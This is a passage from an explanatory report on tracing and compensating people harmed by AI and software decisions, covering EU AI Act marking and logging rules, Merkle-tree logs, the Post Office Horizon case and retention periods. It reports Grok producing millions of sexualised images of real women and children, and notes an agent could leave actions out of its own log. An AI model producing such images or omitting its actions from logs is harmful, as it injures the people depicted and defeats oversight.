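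False statements in text may be easier to trace to a victim than images. Suppose a chatbot told 300 users that a particular plumber had a conviction for fraud. If the provider kept the chatbot's answers, it could search them for the plumber's name, though the results might include conversations about other people with that name. An image of a stranger usually comes with no name to search for.

### The EU's marking duty

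Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

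The duty is meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content, which is only a first step towards redress. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that providers don't have to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. Detection tools must show whether content is AI-generated, but the guidelines don't require them to show who requested it or who appears in it.

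Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the description of the metadata. Fingerprinting and logging are optional, although a log is the only one of these records that would normally lead to an account. The first draft had required both "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields.

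Keeping the other two anonymous helps protect privacy. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code recommends adding further metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. A provider could instead include a random number in the credential and keep the record linking that number to the account on its own servers, although the number might still count as personal data.

The code also does little about short false statements. Freshfields reports that the code's watermarking requirement covers free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 English words, and a false accusation can easily be shorter than that.

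According to IPTC, someone who wants to know which tool made an image must currently upload it to each company's detector in turn. A victim of a sexual deepfake would have to share the image with one company after another. Companies that sign the EU's AI transparency code have until 2 February 2027 to provide a shared way of finding the right detector. They also promise not to remove existing marks when their systems alter someone else's content. But Garina (2026) explains in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that platforms that only host content generally don't count as deployers. Many platforms also strip metadata from uploads.

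### The Grok images

Grok has its own account on the social network X. From late December 2025, users flooded it with requests to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

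The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million would be sexualised.

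The centre also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This is 0.5% of the total, so the estimate is based on about 100 images in the sample. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000.

These figures count images, and nobody can work out the number of victims from them. One plaintiff in the class action alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from a single photo of her at age 11, according to SC Media. A sample of images also doesn't show who the victims are.

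Some evidence suggests that xAI can trace images to users. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July 2026 the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. But xAI may have learned his identity from someone else, such as the police.

The best lead to a victim is the photo the user started from. If the user replied to a woman's own post and asked Grok to undress her, X can follow the reply to her account and notify her. If the user uploaded the photo privately in Grok's separate app, there may be no such link. X restricted the feature on its own site on 14 January, but Engadget reports that the app could still undress people in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok comes in three variants, so a search for victims would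 have to cover the records of all three.

People could also come forward with their own photos. StopNCII, a service that helps to block intimate images, calculates a fingerprint of each image on the person's device and sends only the fingerprint to platforms. xAI could find victims in the same way, but it would need fingerprints of the photos that users uploaded, because the altered images might look too different from the originals to match.

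Facial recognition could find more people, but it would require scanning faces in millions of images and can make false matches, as Rite Aid's system allegedly did. A list of victims would also be dangerous if it leaked. A judge let women suing xAI stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended this use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The ban doesn't cover images that leave intimate parts hidden, so many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside it. Providers of systems intended to make intimate images need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown, so their records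 would identify the people who agreed but not the victims.

In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, although the Commission had not yet opened an investigation (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content (Gulf Daily News, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). In October the British regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation.

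A preservation order stops a company from deleting records, but it can't recover those already deleted or create any that the company never made. If X and xAI didn't store the link between an image and the original photo, the order doesn't help to find the person in it. The order is also meant to give evidence to the Commission, not to victims. When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, the Commission had still not decided the case, and the order had four weeks left.

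## Keeping the log complete and unaltered

The company that keeps a decision log is often the one that will have to pay if the log shows a fault, so it has the means and a motive to change the log. Even if the company is honest, the people seeking compensation have little reason to take its word for that. The log is much better evidence if outsiders can check that nobody has altered it.

### Making changes visible

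The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. It prevents accidental changes and stops most dishonest employees from tampering with the log, but the company itself can usually copy the log to a new store, leave out the unfavorable entries and present the copy as the original.

A hash chain helps to detect changes to the log. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the invented lender alters entry 50,000 in its log of 120,000 applications. That entry's hash changes, so the hash of every later entry changes too.

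But the lender could recalculate all those hashes in less than a second, so the chain protects nobody unless an outsider already has a copy of the last hash. A chain is also a clumsy way to prove that one entry is in the log. For entry 50,000, the lender would have to supply a hash for each of the 70,000 later entries, about 2.2 megabytes in total.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The software builds it in three steps:

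1. It calculates a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and calculates a new hash from each pair.
3. It repeats the second step with the new hashes until only one is left, which is called the root.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software combines the hashes of A and B, combines the hashes of C and D, and then combines the two results into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the lender supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The applicant hashes their own copy of C and combines it with the hash of D, then with the combined hash of A and B. If the result matches the root the lender published earlier, C is in the log and nobody has changed it.

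With 120,000 entries, the first round of pairing leaves 60,000 hashes, the second leaves 30,000, and the 17th leaves only the root. The proof needs one hash from each round, so it takes about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A similar short proof can show that today's log still contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

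The lender also must not be able to replace the root. It can send each new root to an outside party, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service, which records when the root arrived. This process, called anchoring, reveals nothing useful about the applicants.

If the lender anchors its log every midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's entries without anyone noticing, but not those from earlier days. By the time the lender discovers the fault, after 14 months, the outside party already has all the roots from the faulty period. The outside party should show the roots to anyone who asks, or the lender could give one version of the log to a regulator and another to a court.

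Merkle trees are a well-established technology. Zhang notes in *Right to History* (2026) that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses them to record billions of the certificates that websites present to prove their identity.

### What an unaltered log doesn't prove

Anchoring reveals later changes, but it doesn't show that the lender logged every decision. Suppose the lender tries out a new model on 500 applicants, using a separate server that nobody connects to the log. The log's 119,500 entries will all pass the check, even though those 500 decisions are missing.

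An entry can also be false from the start. If the software writes "reviewed by a person" after every refusal, whether or not anyone looked at the case, the tree preserves the false entries as well as the true ones.

The lender can still lose or delete data. The anchored root would help show that entries are missing, but it couldn't replace them. A court might penalise the lender for the loss, but the penalty wouldn't identify the 4,500 people the lender wrongly refused.

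*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that a system records its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs, where changes can be detected. An assessor still has to check separately whether such a log is complete and accurate.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office had access to a broadly similar protected log and still blamed postmasters for losses they hadn't caused. In 2000 it introduced Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that the IT company Fujitsu ran for it. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office generally held the postmaster responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. A group of 555 postmasters sued. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court's ruling on the software, Fraser (2019) found that it contained many bugs that could cause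 such shortfalls.

Fujitsu kept audit data in a store that nobody was supposed to be able to change. The data included a full record of the keys that staff pressed at the branch counter. Fraser called it "the best evidence available" of what had happened on Horizon. But the Post Office didn't consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied on management data from other systems, such as Credence.

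Credence and the audit data could disagree. The judgment, also published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), describes a case from the Lepton branch in October 2012. A customer paid a £76.09 phone bill, and the payment was then reversed in the accounts. The Post Office asked the postmaster for the money, and he paid. But he denied having reversed the payment, and he hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. Credence showed that he had reversed it, but when a Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, it showed that he hadn't. Fraser pointed out that if the postmaster had paid without objecting, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't owed and the error would never have come to light.

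Credence was also easier to alter. In 2011 the accounting firm EY found that several users could change its reports, including those the Post Office might use as evidence, without a documented request, test or approval. Outside developers could make uncontrolled changes to its software and data. Credence's clock differed from Fujitsu's by an hour, which made it harder to match the two sets of records.

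The Post Office's contract allowed a certain number of requests for audit data each year, after which Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each one. Some internal documents suggested that this charge discouraged the Post Office from asking more often. The Post Office argued that it would be disproportionate to check the audit data before every correction to a branch's accounts. Fraser agreed, but saw no good reason not to check it when a postmaster disputed a shortfall, especially in a criminal case.

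In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 postmasters. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. In many of the cases, prosecutors never obtained the audit data. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions.

Another weakness of the audit data was that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the postmaster's knowledge. According to Fraser, Fujitsu tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and the Post Office had made misleading public statements as a result. In the original version of Horizon, Fujitsu staff could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch. A store that nobody can alter would preserve that transaction as if the postmaster had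 entered it. Until July 2015, Fujitsu's logs recorded when its most privileged users logged on and off but not what they did in between.

Fujitsu's records of technical faults were also unreliable in places. Fraser found that staff had too often closed an incident record with a misleading code after ruling out user error in that same record. An anchored hash would have protected the misleading code from alteration but would not have corrected it. Fujitsu did not disclose 5,000 entries from its log of known errors until September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

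By 31 July 2026, about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, including about £704 million in fixed sums to more than 9,300 people (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). In October, Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* (2026) that the total had passed £1.7 billion and that 87% of claims were settled. People whom the Post Office wrongly prosecuted have until next summer to apply. Legal fees for running the schemes had reached £126.1 million by the end of June, not counting the claimants' own lawyers (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026).

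### Receipts, counts and independent custody

Giving every affected person a numbered receipt can reveal missing entries. The invented lender already prints a decision reference on its refusal letters. It could add a hash of the log entry and sign both digitally. An applicant could later ask for proof that their entry is in the log. If the lender couldn't provide it, the signed receipt would show that the lender had made a decision and failed to log it properly.

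Only a few people need to check their receipts to expose a large gap. If each of the 500 applicants missing from the log has a 1% chance of asking for proof, the chance that at least one of them asks is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. If only one applicant is missing, the chance is 1%, so receipts are much better at detecting systematic gaps than single omissions. Receipts also require the operator to contact the person at the time. Rite Aid didn't tell shoppers that it was scanning their faces.

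The lender can also compare its log with records that other companies keep for their own purposes. If the credit bureau billed it for 120,000 reports and the log has only 119,500 entries, 500 reports are unaccounted for. The lender should match individual reference numbers as well as totals, because 500 duplicate entries would hide 500 missing ones. The comparison is more reliable if the other record doesn't depend on the logging software. If the same program writes the log entry and sends the refusal letter, one crash can prevent both, and the counts will still match. For systems that pay benefits or collect debts, the bank's record of payments is a good source.

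False entries are harder to catch. A receipt that includes the main inputs lets the applicant notice, for example, that the lender recorded the wrong income. The log should also show whether each action was taken by a customer, by the software automatically or by support staff, since blame in the Lepton case depended on this. Each member of staff should have a separate login.

Independent custody means that someone other than the operator receives and keeps a copy of each log entry as the operator makes it. This protects against both loss and alteration, whereas anchoring a root protects only against alteration. But the custodian has to be independent of everyone who might be at fault. Fujitsu was separate from the Post Office, but it ran the software whose reliability was in dispute. Access also has to be affordable, or people may not get the records when they need them. The contract could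 require the custodian to release a person's records in any dispute and the operator to pay for it.

### Logs at several companies

The lender's payslip software also involves a vendor and a model developer, and all three may keep separate logs. Even if no log has been altered, it could be impossible to combine them because they use different reference numbers or their clocks show different times, as Credence's and Fujitsu's did.

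The companies can avoid much of this by passing the lender's decision reference along with every request. The vendor can also return a hash of its log entry with each result, for the lender to store in its own log. If the vendor later changes the entry, the hash will no longer match, and if the vendor deletes it, the lender can still prove that it existed. The same arrangement works between the vendor and the developer. None of the companies has to show the others its full log, but each has to keep its entries for as long as the others might need them.

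### Agents on a user's own computer

If someone runs an agent on their own computer, there may be no company keeping a log. Zhang's paper describes PunkGo, a prototype that records an agent's actions in a Merkle tree on the user's machine. In one test, Zhang logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The proof for that entry then failed, correctly revealing the change.

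PunkGo added little overhead in tests. On a desktop computer, it took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process and log an action, depending on the type of action, and handled about 400 actions a second. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof contained 14 hashes (448 bytes) and took about 19 milliseconds to produce. Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries but found it impractical, because the prototype reloads all the stored hashes whenever it adds an entry. The invented lender's log would therefore be too large for the current version. Zhang considers this fixable, and the public certificate logs already use much larger trees.

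PunkGo's log can also be incomplete. An agent acts, for example by running a program, and then reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not its accuracy. If the agent doesn't report an action, the log has no entry for it. PunkGo also doesn't log attempts that it rejects for exceeding the agent's permissions, so the log wouldn't show that an agent had repeatedly tried to open files it had no right to change.

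The design protects the user from the agent, but it doesn't protect other people if the user tampers with the log. Anyone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the database and build a new tree. Anchoring would expose this. PunkGo can already export signed roots for anchoring, but Zhang hasn't yet built the part that sends them to an outside party. If an agent emailed the whole street a false accusation about a neighbour, the neighbour might sue the user, who controls the only detailed log of how it happened and could rewrite it.

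## What the law requires to be logged and how long to keep it

Protecting a log from tampering is no use if the company never recorded the right events, or deleted the records before anyone found the fault. Logging costs money and creates privacy risks, so many companies will probably keep what the law requires and little more. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the main logging requirements for AI systems. These requirements don't apply yet, and compensation isn't one of their purposes.

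### The logging duty in the AI Act

The logging duty covers only systems the Act calls high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets credit, a job, a school place or a state benefit. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and an AI system that keeps such a product safe can also be high-risk. Most chatbots and image generators fall under neither annex, so the duty probably doesn't cover a tool like Grok's image generator.

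The EU AI Act also applies only to software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that just follows rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI, so the duty probably wouldn't have covered Capture, Horizon or Robodebt.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

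- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after releasing it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Each purpose concerns the system as a whole. The hypothetical lender needs only dates and totals to notice that approvals have dropped since an update, but it can't compensate the people affected without knowing who they were and what data the model received about them.

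As Mahale points out, the Act prescribes minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The log must include:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

If a European shop used facial recognition as Rite Aid did, its log would therefore have to include the picture of each shopper the system matched with the watchlist. That would help show who was exposed. But the log wouldn't have to include the version of the system or what staff did to the shopper, and it would rarely include the shopper's name.

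For credit, hiring and benefits, the provider decides what to log, as long as the log serves the three purposes. A log with the date, score and any error code for each application might be enough to comply, but it wouldn't help the lender pick out the 4,500 people it wrongly refused.

### How long the records last

The Act requires companies to keep design documents for much longer than logs.

| Article | Who must keep the record | Record | Minimum period |
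|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents and compliance certificates | 10 years after the provider releases the system |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |

Mahale notes that the documents, which contain nothing about any individual, must be kept 20 times as long as the logs. Article 18 also requires each EU country to decide how authorities can still get the documents if the provider goes bankrupt, but Article 19 has no such rule for logs.

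The ten years start when the provider releases the system. If a lender uses it for 12 years, the provider may already have thrown away the documents by the time the lender makes its last decisions.

Six months is a minimum. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and a regulator could argue that six months is too short for credit decisions, which can affect people for years. However, the Act doesn't explain what makes a period appropriate, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. A company that wants to save money has little reason to keep its logs longer than that.

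Banks and some other financial institutions must instead keep the logs as part of the records they already keep under EU financial services law, so how long they keep them depends on that law. Mahale notes that those record-keeping rules weren't designed for working out what caused a decision.

The phrase "under its control" also limits what each company must keep when several are involved. In the earlier payslip software example, the lender might hold the final result, the vendor the wages that the software read, and the model developer the model's original answers. The lender and vendor would each have to keep only their own part. Article 19 might not apply to the developer, because it supplied a component and not the high-risk system itself.

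Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the same problem in hiring. Working with a bank's software and compliance teams, they turned the Act's requirements into a checklist for a recruitment system built on another company's model. They conclude that the system's provider is responsible for complying but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer.

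Article 21 lets authorities demand the logs from a provider if they give reasons. It does not give this right to the people the system affected. An authority that asks after six months may find that the provider has legally deleted the logs.

The European Commission's AI Office can now prevent this for some systems. Under the July 2026 amendments to the Act, it can order a company to keep any data needed to check its compliance. This power covers AI built into very large online platforms and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore seems to cover Grok on X, but not a bank's own credit model. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so the logs may already have been deleted by the time it orders a company to keep them.

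### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The logging and record-keeping rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date, the European Union postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

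The duties may turn out to be lighter for Annex I systems. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law offers equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's logging and record-keeping rules in those cases.

Many systems will be exempt even after these dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the new rules start. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If a vendor sells a credit-scoring system to one lender in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged system to 100 more lenders in 2030, and none of the lenders will need to keep logs under the Act.

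Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, so a student-finance agency like DUO would have to comply from then. A private lender with an old model might never have to.

A recital in the original Act, which is explanatory and not binding, treats a significant change as essentially the same as a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But a system released before the rules applied may never have had such an assessment. A lender that retrains its model every year on newer data, using the same design, could plausibly argue that it has made no significant change.

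### Whether people already have a right to an explanation

Mahale argues that the postponement has left a gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on Annex III systems, and Article 73 requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents. The EU didn't postpone the chapter containing both articles, so Mahale concludes that they have applied since 2 August 2026. If so, for 16 months people can demand explanations and providers must investigate incidents, but nobody has to keep the logs that would help with either.

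Article 86 covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, if the person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision but, as Mahale notes, doesn't have to explain how the system arrived at its output.

Such an explanation could still expose some faults. If the lender tells an applicant that they were refused for earning only 600 euros a month, they may realise that the software has read their weekly wage as monthly. But if the model received the right data and gave too much weight to a recent change of job, the applicant would probably see nothing wrong with the explanation.

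Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This could help preserve the faulty version for a replay, but only for a short time. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A fault that led to wrong refusals without disadvantaging any particular group might not qualify.

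One objection to Mahale's claim is that Articles 73 and 86 apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is among the rules that the EU postponed. If no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, the two articles can't apply to any system before then.

This objection isn't conclusive. The July 2026 regulation also added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. According to the recitals, Article 4a applies early so that providers can prepare for the later requirements. That would make little sense if no system legally counted as high-risk until those requirements began.

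Article 111(2) seems a bigger problem for Mahale's claim. Apart from the Act's outright bans, it exempts the operators of older systems from "this Regulation", not only from the logging rules. All systems in use today predate the cut-off, so on a literal reading their operators don't yet owe anyone an explanation or an investigation under the Act. Mahale's supporters could reply that the recitals describe the exemption as a grace period for rules that don't apply yet, so it shouldn't suspend rules that already apply.

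The literal reading seems more likely to prevail, but no court appears to have decided the question. Someone who is refused a loan in early 2027 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. EU data protection law already gives people a separate right to information about fully automated decisions.

### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from Article 12. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has asked for such a standard on logging, but Mahale found that the specification for it is only 32 words long and simply requires the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12.

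The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard, prEN 18229-1. Its table of contents, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 12 closely. It has headings for events that suggest a risk, possible substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider and the deployer, privacy, and retention, but none for affected people or compensation. The draft may still require useful records under one of these headings. According to Mahale, the consultation on the draft ended on 20 August 2026, and drafts at that stage aren't public.

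Smith explains that the European standard takes its technical foundation from ISO/IEC 24970, the draft international standard mentioned earlier. The European standard then connects that foundation to the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as designed for use with a risk management system, which again suggests that compensation wasn't the main aim.

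The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*), and the European edition of the international standard on 14 June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). That would give providers about six months to adapt their systems before the logging duty starts.

CEN and CENELEC can speed up work on the AI Act standards by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. If they skip the vote on the logging standard, a consumer group's request for a field identifying the affected person would also have to wait.

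The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how providers manage quality but doesn't address what their systems log.

### Working out a retention period

A retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. For redress, it has to be long enough that the record of the first faulty decision still exists when someone discovers the fault and stops the deletion.

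The invented lender's faulty version ran for six months, and the lender discovered the problem in month 14. Suppose it deletes each record a fixed time after the decision. The share of affected records that it still has on the day of discovery is

(R − T + L) / L

where R is the retention period, T is the time from the start of the fault to its discovery, and L is how long the fault lasted, all in months. A result below zero means that no records are left, and a result above one means that they all are. With 12 months' retention, the share is (12 − 14 + 6) / 6, or two thirds.

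| Retention period | Affected applications still on record | Wrongly refused people among them | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 80,000 | 3,000 | 6 million euros |
| 24 months | 120,000 | 4,500 | 9 million euros |

These figures assume that the wrong refusals were spread evenly over the six months. If the lender kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, it would have deleted the last of its records of the 4,500 people two months before it discovered the fault.

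With 12 months' retention, the lender also needs to act fast. For every month that automatic deletion continues after the discovery, the lender loses the records of another 20,000 applications, including those of 750 people it wrongly refused, and after four months none are left. Someone needs the authority to stop deletion as soon as a fault is seriously suspected, before anyone has proved it.

The best retention period depends heavily on how long faults go unnoticed. The next table shows what records would remain if the same six-month fault were discovered later.

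| Retention period | Found in month 14 | Found in month 30 | Found in month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | None |
| 12 months | Two thirds | None | None |
| 24 months | All | None | None |
| 48 months | All | All | None |
| 60 months | All | All | All |

When a fault lasts only a short time, discovering it slightly later can mean losing all the records instead of none. Better monitoring can therefore partly replace longer retention. If the lender had discovered the fault in month six, when the faulty version stopped running, even six months' retention would have preserved every record.

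Wrong refusals are especially hard for lenders to notice. If a model wrongly approves people, some of them stop paying and the lender sees its losses rise. People it wrongly refuses never get the loan, so they leave no repayment history to show that the model was wrong.

Real faults can last much longer than the lender's. Wells Fargo improperly denied loan modifications for at least seven years. A company that kept records for 24 months would have at most 29% of the records from a seven-year fault, even if it discovered the fault on the last day. The government commissioned its investigation of Capture only in 2024, about 25 years after the software's last known versions, which is longer than any ordinary retention period.

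How long to keep records also depends on the limitation period, the time within which someone must bring a legal claim. If a company deletes its records before this period ends, people may still be able to sue after the evidence is gone. German law, for example, generally gives people three years from the end of the year in which they learned of their claim, or should have. For financial losses, the overall limit is usually ten years from when the claim arose.

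Suppose the invented lender is in Germany, and the applicant in the sample record, dated 12 May 2025, is one of the people it wrongly refused. If the lender tells the applicant about the fault in 2026, the applicant has until the end of 2029 to sue, more than four and a half years after the refusal. If nobody tells the applicant and they had no way of knowing, they may have until May 2035.

### Longer retention rules elsewhere

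Other rules show that lawmakers can require much longer retention than the AI Act does.

| Rule | Main records | Minimum period | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used to assess it, decision notice and reasons | 25 months | When the lender notifies the applicant |
| California's employment regulations | Applications, personnel records and data from automated decision systems | 4 years | When the employer makes the record or takes the decision, whichever is later |
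| EU blood safety directive | Data linking each donation to its donor and recipient | 30 years | The directive doesn't specify |

Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. It would still require a US lender in the invented lender's position to keep the files of everyone it had refused, including the information it used to decide. For loans to small businesses, the lender would have to keep the files for only 12 months, so about a third of them could already be gone. A lender that learns it is under investigation must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

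Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if software makes a decision using only information someone entered from a written application, the lender can keep that information instead of the full application. This preserves the software's inputs, but rerunning the decision on them would repeat any mistake made during data entry.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep files for 25 months, which once covered the two years that people had to sue. Congress extended that time limit to five years in 2010, but the retention period stayed the same. A borrower can now bring a claim on time almost three years after the lender legally deleted the file.

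California's record-keeping rules fit its deadlines for legal claims better. Since October 2025, they have expressly required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes data the system used or produced, and any data used to develop or customise it for that employer. People generally have three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, then a year to sue once the agency gives them permission. The general federal rule requires private employers to keep hiring records for only one year.

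Four years of data could reveal a pattern like the age discrimination at iTutorGroup. However, the California rules don't expressly require employers to keep a working copy of the model, so an employer might have every applicant's data but be unable to rerun the version that rejected a particular applicant.

EU Directive 2002/98/EC requires blood tracing records to be kept for 30 years. Infections passed on through blood can take years to cause symptoms, and scientists may discover a new one long after a transfusion. If a donor turns out to have been infected, the blood service needs to find everyone who received their blood. If a patient falls ill, it needs to trace the infection back to the donor and then find the other recipients.

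The blood records can be short because they only need to link a donor, a numbered donation, a hospital and a recipient. A doctor can then test the recipient for the infection. An AI operator can also keep a short record linking each person to the version that handled their case, but it has no equivalent test to show which of them were harmed. Without the inputs, the lender couldn't tell which refusals were wrong, although recording the score too would narrow the search.

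Storage costs don't prevent a company from keeping such records for a long time. Thirty years of the lender's full records would take up only 720 gigabytes. The main reason to delete them is privacy, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

The lender could therefore delete the most detailed records first. If it could justify these periods under data protection law, a reasonable schedule might be:

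| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, including the inputs | 5 years after the decision | Covers a discovery up to 5 years after the fault began, and the German applicant's 2029 deadline |
| Short record with the decision reference, date, version, score, result and contact link | 10 years after the decision | Covers the usual German limit for people who never learned of the fault |
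| Each model version and its settings | 5 years after its last decision | Allows a replay for as long as any full record from that version exists |

The retention period for a model version starts with its last decision, unlike the ten-year period in Article 18, so even a version used for many years is kept at least as long as the records it produced.

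## The privacy cost of keeping records and ways to reduce it

Keeping an applicant's file for five years costs the invented lender almost nothing, but it puts the applicant at risk, because anyone who gets hold of the file can see their income, rent, debts and job history. To find the 4,500 people it wrongly refused, the lender has to keep records on all 120,000 who applied while the faulty version was running, or about 26 unharmed people for each victim. If it kept only the refusals, there would still be seven unharmed people for each victim, and it would be unable to find approved applicants harmed by a different fault, such as one that set their interest rate too high.

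The lender can't know in advance which six months will matter, so in practice it has to keep far more than six months of records. With five years' retention and 240,000 applications a year, it would hold 1.2 million full records at any time, of which the 4,500 victims would account for about one in 267. It needs some of the other records anyway because those applicants became borrowers, so the extra intrusion falls mainly on people it refused, who may never deal with it again.

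### How retained records can hurt people

The most obvious danger is a leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Later that year the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry guessed the password "123456" and got into the system behind McHire, a chatbot that screens applicants for jobs at McDonald's. A rejected applicant might need records from such a system to prove discrimination, but the researchers could have reached as many as 64 million of them, with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

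Records can also be used in court against the people they describe. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies, alleging that they had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked about his father's remark that he might get a million-dollar settlement. A lawyer at a firm involved in the case said the messages did not affect the outcome. Even so, some people might not seek compensation if doing so meant handing their chats to the other side.

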